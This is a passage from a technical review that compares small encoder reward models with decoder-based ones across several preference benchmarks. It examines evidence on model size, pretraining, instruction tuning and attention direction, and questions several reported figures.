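The larger model's lead comes mostly from Factuality, Focus and Ties. In the other three domains, the models score within four points of each other, which is within sampling error. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because EvalForge scored its own model using the input format the model was trained on and took the other model's scores from the leaderboard.

A reward model that picks the best of four answers 30% of the time is not much use for general purposes, so EvalForge is right to recommend it only for data like UltraFeedback. But EvalForge also claims that encoder reward models as a category score near the floor on this benchmark, and its only evidence is these two models.

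### What a score below chance implies

A reward model that has learned nothing relevant to a domain should score close to chance. On the 495 Focus prompts, random guessing would score between about 21% and 29% in 19 out of 20 tests. A model that scores 15.8% must be responding to a real difference between the correct answer and the wrong ones, but in the wrong direction.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on flipped labels. The worst of them scored 6.1 because it had learned the reversed preferences well.

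Under the normal model from the previous section, a score of 15.8% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 39%. Multiplying every score the reward model assigns by -1 would reverse every comparison, giving 61% on pairs and about 36% on best-of-4, but it would also ruin the model's results in Math and Safety.

The way Malik and colleagues built Focus suggests what the signal might be. They had a language model rewrite each prompt slightly and used answers to the rewritten prompts as the wrong answers. For a prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers cover the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. Each is a sensible answer to a different question, so a reward model can reliably identify the correct answer only by comparing it with the prompt.

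A reward model that ignored the prompt would score 25% on Focus if the correct and wrong answers looked equally good. OpenAssistant's 27.7% is consistent with that. To score well below 25%, a model has to rate the wrong answers higher. EvalForge reports that its model favours longer and more elaborate answers whether or not they are correct, and attributes this bias to UltraFeedback. If the rewritten prompts tended to produce longer wrong answers, this bias alone could explain such a low score. Comparing the lengths of the correct and wrong answers would test this, but EvalForge reports no such comparison.

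If the bias is the cause, training on more UltraFeedback pairs could make the Focus score worse, because the model would learn the same preference more thoroughly. A score well below chance suggests that the model learned a preference that the benchmark's labels contradict, whereas a score at chance could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has never seen a relevant example.

### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa and PairRM on RewardBench

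The older RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%, shows the same pattern in more detail. Lambert and colleagues report overall scores of 54.3 for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa and 59.2 for PairRM. The table shows scores for the four main sections and some of their subsets.

| Section or subset | Pairs | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 358 | 83.2 | 90.2 |
| **Chat Hard** | 456 | 22.8 | 52.2 |
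| Ordinary LLMBar pairs | 100 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| Rejected answer fits a similar prompt | 134 | 5.2 | 42.5 |
| **Safety** | 740 | 75.1 | 40.1 |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 82.0 | 9.0 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 250 | 83.2 | 95.2 |
| **Reasoning** | 1,431 | 34.0 | 49.0 |
| Math | 447 | 4.3 | 33.3 |
| Code in six languages | 984 | 63.7 | 64.6 |

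PairRM's 49.0 on Reasoning is close to chance because it averages a code score about nine standard errors above chance and a math score about seven below. The chosen answers in the math subset are reference solutions written by people, and the rejected ones are a language model's wrong attempts. A reward model that scores language models' writing style higher would get most of these pairs wrong. Language models wrote all the math answers in RewardBench 2, so this bias couldn't lower scores there in the same way, and OpenAssistant's model does better on Math than in any other domain of that benchmark.

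In the Safety category, PairRM seems to consistently pick the answer that does what the user asked, even when the benchmark labels the refusal as correct. It chose the refusal for only 9 of the 100 dangerous requests and 1 of the 100 offensive ones. When the request was harmless and the correct answer was the helpful one, PairRM chose it 95.2% of the time.

Results for Better-PairRM, another developer's variant of PairRM, suggest that this behaviour comes from the training data. The variant scores 83.2 on Safety and chooses the refusal for 73% of dangerous requests and 94% of offensive ones. Lambert and colleagues also tested both models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where the variant matches 69.2% of the labels and the original 49.2%. On Chat Hard, however, the variant scores 39.3, about 13 points below the original.

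Some of the figures for OpenAssistant's model are hard to believe. It got 1 of 164 C++ pairs right and all 164 Python pairs, although in both subsets the correct and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens. It also got all of the 37 hardest pairs from MT-Bench, a chat test, right and none of the 93 pairs in two adversarial LLMBar subsets. PairRM's scores don't vary this sharply across these subsets.

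All-or-nothing results like these would appear if the software had shifted the scores of all the chosen answers in a subset relative to the rejected ones. The Hugging Face library's faulty handling of DeBERTa batches is one possible source, though random errors like those Interconnects measured would push accuracy towards 50% rather than towards 0% or 100%. The model's 5.2% accuracy on pairs whose rejected answer fits a similar prompt is also doubtful because it would imply a best-of-4 score below 1%, yet the model scored 27.7% on Focus, which Malik and colleagues built in much the same way. The prompts differ, but the gap is very large. The low scores on Chat Hard and Reasoning are therefore weak evidence about what the model learned.

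Lambert and colleagues also report OpenAssistant's results on older preference test sets. The model gets 76.7% on summaries and 70.9% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, both of which match data in its training mixture. It gets 33.8% on Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit users' votes and was not in the mixture. If the scoring was sound, the model did worse than chance and tended to predict the opposite of the users' votes.

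### TinyRM

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) reports much better results from encoders of similar size. The models, called TinyRM, are built on the 150-million and 400-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT, a newer encoder. Pan first tried the usual method, a score layer on top of a pooled vector, and then a method that labels each token of an answer as chosen or rejected. Both did worse than turning the comparison into a fill-in-the-blank question.

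The input begins with an instruction such as "Which response is more correct?" and continues with both answers, numbered 0 and 1. It ends with a sentence stating that the better option is choice number blank. The model fills the blank using the word-filling layer it already has from pretraining, so it doesn't need a new score layer. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log P(\text{correct digit in the blank} \mid \text{instruction, answer 0, answer 1}).$$

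If the layer gives the two digits raw values $z_0$ and $z_1$, and we consider only those digits, the probability of choosing answer 1 is $\sigma(z_1 - z_0)$. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but each value depends on both answers, as in PairRM.

Pan also limited how much of the pretrained network could change. One method was to freeze the lower layers, which leaves their weights as pretraining set them. The other was DoRA, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

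$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert},$$

where the norm is taken column by column. Training adjusts the column lengths $m$ and two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, while $W$ itself stays fixed. With the rank of 128 that Pan used, the thin matrices for a 1,024-by-1,024 weight matrix hold about 262,000 numbers, a quarter of the million or so in the full matrix. Only the Reasoning models used DoRA.

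Pan trained a separate reward model for each of three domains and compared them with a single model trained on all the data. The scores are accuracies on RewardBench, with the Chat and Chat Hard categories merged.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One 400M model for all domains | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
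| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

The specialists average 86.4, the same score Pan lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial language model acting as judge. Like such a judge, TinyRM receives both answers at once, while standard RewardBench scoring gives a reward model such as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa one answer at a time. Pan acknowledges that this difference prevents a like-for-like comparison, but argues that real applications could also supply both answers. That works when there are two candidates to compare, but not in reinforcement learning that needs a separate score for each new answer.

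The specialists also need prompts to be sorted by domain in advance. RewardBench's section labels do this, but chatbot users don't label their requests. Pan tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights but could not get a model that did well in every domain. The single model is therefore the fairer comparison with other reward models, although it too received a different instruction for each domain.

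Merging Chat with Chat Hard also raises the average, because the merged domain is the specialists' weakest and gets less weight. It makes up a third of Pan's average. In the original benchmark, the two are separate sections that together make up half of the overall score, or about 44% if the older test sets are included at half weight.

Pan's score of 82.8 for OpenAssistant's model on Chat is probably a mistake. Pan describes the merged score as a weighted average, but weighting Lambert and colleagues' scores of 83.2 on Chat and 22.8 on Chat Hard by the number of prompts gives about 49. The leaderboard entry had evidently changed by the time Pan used it, since the Reasoning and Safety scores differ slightly from the earlier ones. But even with a perfect score on Chat, the model would need at least 69% on Chat Hard to reach 82.8. Replacing 82.8 with 49 lowers OpenAssistant's average from 64.9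 to about 54, so TinyRM's lead may be larger than Pan reports.

### How Pan chose the training data and settings

TinyRM's training data also gives it an advantage on RewardBench. The Reasoning specialist was trained on 54,600 pairs from Skywork's preference collection. The Safety specialist was trained on 15,200 Skywork pairs and 26,900 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The Chat specialist was trained on 7,220 Skywork pairs, 14,300 from WebGPT and 161,000 from HH-RLHF. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork collection as curated to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. Pan used a version without the examples that overlap with RewardBench, so TinyRM can't have simply memorized them. But the remaining pairs may resemble the benchmark's in their topics and in what counts as a good answer, so RewardBench tests generalization less for TinyRM than for OpenAssistant's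 older model.

Pan chose the settings with an automated search over the learning rate, the DoRA rank, the number of frozen layers and the wording of the instruction, but doesn't state which data the search used to compare them. If it used RewardBench, the published scores are too high. Suppose the search tried 50 equally accurate Chat models. With a standard error of 1.4 points on the 814 Chat pairs, the highest scorer would be roughly 3 points above its true accuracy, or less because all 50 were tested on the same pairs. This selection could raise a specialist's score by a few points, but it couldn't explain a rise from near chance to 79%.

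The number of frozen layers in the best models follows no obvious pattern, which makes it hard to attribute the results to freezing any particular part of the network. The large Chat specialist has 26 of its 28 layers frozen, while the small one has 2 of 22. For Reasoning, the large model has 12 frozen layers and the small one has 17. Pan leaves separate tests of the fill-in-the-blank format, DoRA and freezing to future work, and gives no scores for the two methods that did worse.

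The single model's lower score than the specialists on Reasoning could come from its data mixture, its training method or the difficulty of learning three tasks at once. More than half of its 279,000 training pairs came from HH-RLHF, and only a fifth were Reasoning pairs. It was also trained without DoRA. The three 150M specialists score higher on average, but they have 450 million parameters in total, so they aren't a smaller system than the single model.

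Pan suspected that decoders do better on Chat because most of them have already trained on conversations. Training on conversations from OpenAssistant's second public dataset for one epoch raised the encoder's Chat accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%. This suggests that some of an encoder's weakness on chat comes from missing training rather than its architecture, although Pan's paper doesn't report the same step for a decoder.

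Even the single TinyRM model scores 75.6, far above OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, which has about the same number of parameters. An encoder of this size can therefore do well on at least one benchmark outside its own held-out data. The comparison doesn't show why TinyRM scores higher, because the two models differ in pretrained encoder, preference data and scoring format. Pan reports no results on the harder RewardBench 2.

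### Encoder reward models in 2026

EvalForge's DeBERTa is one of the few encoder reward models from 2026 with published benchmark scores. Reward-model researchers still tend to use OpenAssistant's February 2023 model as their example of an encoder. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) includes this model in a list of reward models, and it was the only small encoder in Luo and colleagues' 2026 competition. Many comparisons between encoders and decoders therefore use a three-year-old encoder, trained on early preference data, and much newer decoders.

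Some newer encoders rate an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) presents one of these, PrefBERT, a ModernBERT model with 150 million parameters that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. It learned to predict quality ratings from examples rated from 1 to 5. Because PrefBERT needs a good reference answer, its results can't be compared with those of a reward model that sees only the prompt and the answer.

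## What decoder-based classifiers gain from size, pretraining and instruction tuning

OpenAssistant's DeBERTa has 435 million parameters and scores 32.0 on RewardBench 2. Skywork's smallest recent reward model, a decoder-based classifier with about 600 million parameters, scores 61.3. Such a small difference in size is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap, but the decoder also started from a much newer base model and was trained on far more preference data. Several research groups have varied these factors separately, though only in decoders, and their results give a rough idea of how much each one affects the score.

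### One recipe, seven base models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven reward models on the same 26 million preference pairs, which they had selected using a mix of human and language-model labels. All seven use the Bradley–Terry loss and were trained on inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens. They differ mainly in their base models, four of which come from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family. The last column shows the average score across RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two parts of PPE.

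| Base model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard comparisons | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 57.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

Increasing Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds 16.9 points on RewardBench 2, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The gain varies by domain. Ties rises from 34.0 to 72.9, Factuality from 58.2 to 79.8 and Focus from 79.4 to 96.4, while Math rises only from 71.6 to 77.0. Ties alone accounts for almost 40% of the overall gain.

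On RM-Bench, increasing the size of the Qwen3 model mostly improves accuracy on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one. The smallest model gets 54.8% of these right and the largest gets 70.1%. On the easy comparisons, accuracy rises only from 90.3% to 91.9%.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model is an exception to this pattern. It beats Qwen3 8B by 5.9 points on RewardBench 2 and by 16.4 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while the two smaller Llama models score about what Qwen3 models of their size would. The two 8B models were trained on the same pairs, so the difference must come from the base model or how well the recipe suits it.

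In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) suspects contamination, possibly from an interaction between Llama's own training and Skywork's preference data. Most of these benchmarks had been public since October 2024, but outsiders couldn't check for overlap because Skywork had not released its 26 million pairs. Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions, whose prompts include an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times. Wang deleted this instruction, which doesn't affect which answer is correct, and the repeated letters in the answers, then scored the reward models again.

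The Llama 3.1 8B model lost 4.6 points, Qwen3 8B lost 5.9, and two older Skywork models lost 5.5 and 5.8. An experimental version of the Llama model, which Skywork trained on 40 million pairs, lost 13.6, which is a good reason to distrust its JudgeBench score. Contamination doesn't explain the standard Llama model's lead over Qwen3, since the Llama model lost slightly less. RewardBench 2 is also harder to contaminate, since it came out only in June 2025, a month before Wang's post.

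### The best scores in 2026

In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 ranking, Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B model comes first with a score of 84.1. A judge built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is second with 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also used as a judge, scores 79.5. Skywork itself measured a score of 86.5 for the experimental Skywork model.

Newer judges have caught up with the standard model. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a language model that writes its verdicts, built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It scores 85.0 on RewardBench 2, 91.5 on RM-Bench and 82.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 84.1, 92.8 and 80.0 for Skywork's Llama model. With a 122-billion-parameter base model, the same method scores lower on RewardBench 2 (82.9) and much lower on RM-Bench (84.2), but higher on JudgeBench (85.2).

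Larger reward models can have a smaller advantage on unfamiliar kinds of text. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the best of several long research reports. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 61.6 and its 3-billion-parameter model scores 59.8, a gap of 1.8 points. On RewardBench 2, the same two models are 9.4 points apart.

### Why size is an unlikely cause of the 29 points

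Between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the Qwen3 models gain about 4.7 points per doubling. Extending that line down to the size of OpenAssistant's encoder gives

$$4.7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{600}{435}\right) \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

The real slope below 600 million parameters could be steeper, but it would have to be about 13 times steeper to account for the whole gap.

Some much larger decoders also score below Skywork's smallest model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists RewardBench 2 scores of 45.5 for Starling (34 billion parameters), 53.4 for InternLM2 (7 billion) and 58.1 for Eurus (7 billion). These reward models date from 2023 and 2024, and all three still score higher than OpenAssistant's DeBERTa.

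The gaps between the encoder and the 0.6B decoder are largest in Focus (27.7 against 79.4) and Safety (36.7 against 84.4), which together account for more than half of the 29-point overall gap. Growing the decoder from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds less than 10 points in Safety, so the difference between the encoder and the small decoder is distributed across domains differently from the effect of size. Malik and colleagues found an earlier Skywork preference set particularly helpful in Focus and Safety, which makes the training data an obvious possible explanation.

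The two models differ in at least these ways:

| | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | Skywork's smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | To all tokens | To earlier tokens only |
| Parameters | 435 million | About 600 million |
| Pretraining text | About 160 gigabytes, or roughly 40 billion tokens | About 36 trillion tokens |
| Instruction tuning before reward training | None | Yes |
| Preference pairs | Roughly 300,000 | 26 million |
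| Usual input limit | 512 tokens | About 16,000 tokens |
| Release of the reward model | February 2023 | July 2025 |
| RewardBench 2 score | 32.0 | 61.3 |

The figure of 300,000 is estimated from the sizes of the four public datasets in OpenAssistant's mixture. The pretraining figures count distinct text. DeBERTa was trained on its smaller collection many times, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in text, but repetition doesn't add new facts. The amount of pretraining text and the number of preference pairs each differ by a factor of almost 100 or more, while the parameter counts differ by less than half.

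### Forty base models on the same preference data

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained each of 40 chat models, from 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same small preference dataset, HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers. They searched over learning rates separately for each model, so a low score is less likely to come from a badly chosen learning rate.

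Ahrabian and colleagues trained each base model in two ways. The first used the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers. The second trained the reward model to predict human ratings of each answer on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and combined the predicted ratings into a single score with a weighted sum. They chose the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly.

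More than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model, so Llama served as the default in each of three size groups. The table shows RewardBench scores for this default and the best alternative.

| Size group | Trained on | Llama default | Best alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
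| Under 3B | Ratings | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3B to 6B | Pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 3B to 6B | Ratings | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 6B and over | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |
| 6B and over | Ratings | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |

Ahrabian and colleagues describe these as relative gains of 3% to 14%, but the numbers match differences in percentage points. The largest gain is 26% of the Llama score. Part of that gain comes from size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. Size is better controlled in the comparison at 3 billion parameters, where Qwen2.5 beats Llama by 13.6 points with the same preference pairs, the same loss and nearly the same number of parameters.

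The 40 models include three generations of Qwen, which allows a rough test of how much pretraining matters. The scores below are for models trained on ratings, with the number of pretraining tokens in brackets.

| Approximate size | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 62.6 (2.4 trillion) | 61.9 (12 trillion) | 59.0 (18 trillion) |
| 1.5B to 1.8B | 63.0 (2.4 trillion) | 72.9 (7 trillion) | 78.6 (18 trillion) |
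| 7B | 75.2 (4 trillion) | 81.0 (7 trillion) | 86.5 (18 trillion) |

At 1.5 billion parameters and above, each generation of Alibaba's models makes a clearly better reward model than the one before. At half a billion, seven times as much pretraining brings no improvement except with pairs, where the score rises only from 57.7 to 61.6. Alibaba also changed the quality of the text and the later tuning between generations, so the gains can't be attributed to token counts alone. The small encoders are at the bottom of the size range, where more pretraining text did little by itself.

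Across both training methods, the half-billion-parameter decoders score between 57.7 and 62.6 on RewardBench. That is close to PairRM's 59.2 and not far above the 54.3 of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, though some of the DeBERTa model's subset scores look faulty. A small decoder trained on a small preference dataset is therefore about as weak as a small encoder. Skywork's 0.6B model scores 85.2, but it has a newer base and trained on more than 2,000 times as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra 23 points comes from each.

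Training on pairs was also unstable in these experiments. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting with the Bradley–Terry loss than with ratings, so the larger gains in the pairs rows may partly reflect which base models happened to train smoothly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.7 with the Bradley–Terry loss in their experiments, whereas Malik and colleagues got between 88 and 90 on RewardBench from the same base model with larger preference datasets.

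### Predicting a good base model

If pretraining gives a model knowledge that carries over to reward modelling, language model benchmarks should predict which base models make the best reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with their base models' results on 33 common benchmarks. Several correlations reached 0.8 or more. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples people wrote to fool language models.

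A high correlation across 40 models of very different quality doesn't help much in choosing among the best few. The top five models on a given benchmark often overlapped poorly with the top five reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, which kept only five predictors: two coding tests, a test of toxic language, a test of instruction following and the number of parameters. For lists of the top 5 to 10 models, the regression's overlap with the actual best was 18% higher on average than the best single benchmark's. Since the regression kept size alongside the four tests, size seems to carry some information that the tests don't capture.

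They also tried to estimate what text each base model had read. The method takes a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and computes the average log-probability that the model gives each token in the first 2,048:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

A high value is supposed to mean that the document, or something like it, was in the pretraining data. Adding the average value for each source to the regression cut its error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This could mean that the mix of pretraining text affects the reward model, but a stronger language model also gives higher probabilities to text it has never seen, so the averages may just be another measure of general ability.

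### What instruction tuning adds, and whether later stages take it away

A pretrained decoder can continue a text, but it hasn't been trained to hold a conversation. Developers usually add this ability in stages. They start with supervised tuning on examples of good answers, then move to preference training, often with DPO, and may follow that with reinforcement learning. The Tulu 3 project released the model from each stage, so researchers can build a reward model from any of these versions.

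Ahrabian and colleagues did this with ratings from HelpSteer2, and Malik and colleagues did it with about 350,000 preference pairs from the Tulu 3 and Skywork datasets combined. The model in every row started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

| Base model for the reward model | RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues | RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
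| Tulu 3 8B after supervised tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's own tuning) | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both groups found that tuning helps. With HelpSteer2, supervised tuning adds 11.3 points. Chat Hard rises from 53.7 to 70.8 and Safety from 64.7 to 84.9, while Chat barely changes because it was already at 93.9. With the larger datasets, supervised tuning adds only 3.3 points, though Meta's tuning adds 7.9. Alibaba's instruction tuning raises Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2 to 73.3. The gains may be smaller because a reward model can learn from 350,000 pairs some of what it would otherwise get from instruction tuning, although the two benchmarks also differ.

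The drop after supervised tuning is less certain. With HelpSteer2, the score falls 4 points over the later stages, and Reasoning falls the most, from 85.8 to 78.5. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training a model to please people slightly damages its other abilities, but they found the drop in Reasoning surprising because the last stage of Tulu 3 was meant to improve math. Their Bradley–Terry runs show a similar drop, from 62.1 to 58.8. Malik and colleagues found no drop with the combined data. With either dataset alone, the final Tulu model scores 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than the supervised one, roughly the benchmark's sampling error. They also tried far more settings for the supervised model than for the others, which would tend to raise its relative score. The drop may therefore be specific to small preference datasets.

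Encoders like DeBERTa normally go through none of these stages, although Pan's extra training on conversations suggests that they could benefit from something similar.

### Small models with the right background against large ones

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the common view that larger reward models generalize better. Leaderboard results seem to support this view. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models with their RewardBench ranks from September 2025. The three with 27 billion parameters rank 3rd, 4th and 6th, the five with 8 billion rank between 11th and 24th, and the smallest, with 2 billion, ranks 40th. However, these entries aren't independent. All ten use Llama 3 or Gemma 2 base models, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had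 very similar training data.

Controlled comparisons show smaller gains. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct at two sizes on the same combined data. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 76.1. This 3.3-point gain is less than half of what Meta's instruction tuning added at the smaller size. For the Tulu models, the same increase in size added 4.0 points. They tried fewer settings at 70 billion parameters, so a longer search there might have widened both gaps.

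*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on Skywork's older public preference set scores 66.9 on RM-Bench. Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on the same set, scores 67.6. Both score below chance on the hard comparisons, at 42.4% and 42.1% respectively. Tripling the parameters did not reduce the preference for longer and better formatted answers.

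In Malik and colleagues' runs, the choice of base model matters most on Math. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scores 71.6, while the two 70-billion-parameter models trained on the same data score 69.9 (Llama) and 67.8 (Tulu). Math has 183 prompts, so the lead over the larger Llama model is only three questions, and it is safer to call the two level. That is still impressive for a model a tenth of the size. Qwen's language models are known to be strong at math, and the reward model appears to inherit this.

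Part of that strength predates instruction tuning. A reward model built on untuned Qwen2.5 7B scores 68.3 on Math, while one built on untuned Llama 3.1 8B scores 61.2. But the strength appeared only with the right preference data. When Malik and colleagues trained the Qwen Instruct model on the Tulu data alone, it scored 64.5, about the same as a Llama Instruct model of similar size (63.9).

These studies show that decoder base models of the same size can differ by more than 10 points, that instruction tuning usually helps, and that extra parameters help most in small models, but none of the studies includes an encoder. Training DeBERTa on Skywork's 26 million pairs would show how much of the 29-point gap comes from preference data, but only Skywork has that dataset. The reverse experiment, which needs only public models and data, would be to train Qwen3 0.6B on OpenAssistant's 2023 mixture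 with inputs cut to 512 tokens and measure how far above 32.0 it scores.

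## Whether attention direction, input length or the scoring method explains the gap

OpenAssistant's DeBERTa and Skywork's smallest decoder differ in attention direction, input limit, pretraining and preference data. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers need an encoder and a decoder that are otherwise the same. Such pairs have existed since 2025, but the published tests of them don't include judging preferences.

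### Paired encoders and decoders

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ettin suite of paired encoder and decoder models, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size, the two models have the same number of layers, width and training text (up to 2 trillion tokens). They differ only in attention direction and pretraining task, so a gap between their scores could come from either. The decoder gets a training signal from every token, while the encoder gets one only from the tokens hidden from it (30% of the text for most of training, 15% at the end).

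The encoders do better at classification. In the main example, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. After fine-tuning, the encoder with 150 million parameters scores 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scores 88.2. The encoders also do better at retrieval, which involves finding the passage that answers a search query.

The decoders have the higher average on generative tasks, with large leads in completing everyday scenarios and recalling trivia. There are exceptions, such as ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the 400M encoder scores 35.6 and the 400M decoder 33.6. The trivia results may also understate what the encoders learned. Weller and colleagues generate text with an encoder by putting mask tokens at the end of the text, having the model fill in the first one, and repeating. The encoder wasn't pretrained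 to generate text this way, so it could have learned an answer and still fail to produce it.

They also converted finished models from one type to the other by training them for another 50 billion tokens on the opposite task. On MNLI, a decoder converted to an encoder scores about the same as the original decoder. On retrieval, it nearly matches the native encoder (41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters). Encoders converted to decoders match native decoders on generative tasks at 68 million parameters but trail by more than 6 points at 1 billion. The extra training is only about 2.5% of the original amount, so these results don't show whether a longer conversion would close the gaps.

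Among the 1B models, pretraining as an encoder seems to have helped with picking answers but hurt with writing them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the decoder converted from an encoder scores 37.0 and the native decoder scores 27.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to math problems, the converted model scores 18.9 and the native one 32.0. This difference is especially relevant to reward models, which have to recognize good answers but not write them.

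Judging a preference pair resembles MNLI in that the model reads two related texts and outputs a verdict. Ahrabian and colleagues found that ANLI, a harder test of the same kind, was the most consistent predictor of which decoders make good reward models. The Ettin results give no sign that encoders are poor at relating one text to another, and they make it harder to attribute DeBERTa's low scores to bidirectional attention. But MNLI supplies almost 400,000 labelled training examples, and its test questions follow the same labelling rule. Strong MNLI results are therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate on unfamiliar prompts or on tasks that depend on knowing facts.

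The obvious next step is to train an Ettin encoder and its matching decoder on the same preference pairs and test both on RewardBench 2. No published study appears to have done this or compared any other matched encoder and decoder on preference data. Pan notes that there is much less research on encoder reward models than on decoder ones.

### Encoders as safety judges

The closest published comparison concerns safety. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Ettin encoders to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The training labels came from a majority vote of seven automatic judges: five language models following written instructions and two versions of Llama Guard, a decoder that Meta fine-tuned for safety classification. The test set contains 42,899 answers to prompts from two benchmarks not in the training data.

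The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the judge flags) into one number, where 1 is perfect. The 150M encoder scores 0.547 and the 400M encoder 0.449, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scores 0.385. Three of the five instructed language models score higher than both encoders (0.767, 0.706 and 0.615), and the other two do worse.

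The larger encoder's lower score reflects its cutoff for flagging an answer as harmful. It flagged 13.4% of the answers and caught 85% of the harmful ones, but about 70% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The smaller encoder flagged 4.8% and caught 58%. With a stricter cutoff, the larger encoder might have outscored the smaller one.

The encoders' lead over Llama Guard 4 can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the models' training also differed. Jeon and colleagues drew the encoders' training data from a collection of about 563,000 prompts and answers, which they produced with the same four attack techniques as the test set. Llama Guard 4 had no such training. Fine-tuning the matching Ettin decoders on the same labels would have allowed a paired comparison of the two architectures, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

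The test labels are also doubtful. Jeon and colleagues state that each answer inherits the label of its prompt, and most of the prompts are harmful requests. Yet the share of harmful answers in the test set must equal the share a judge flags, times its precision, divided by its recall. For the larger encoder, that gives

$$\frac{0.134 \times 0.304}{0.854} \approx 0.048.$$

Most of the other judges' figures also imply that only about 5% of the answers are labelled harmful. The labels may therefore have come from another source, such as the judges' own verdicts, which would favour the judges. The results still show that a small encoder can learn a judgement that partly carries over to new prompts, but the exact F1 scores deserve little weight.

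### Changing only the attention

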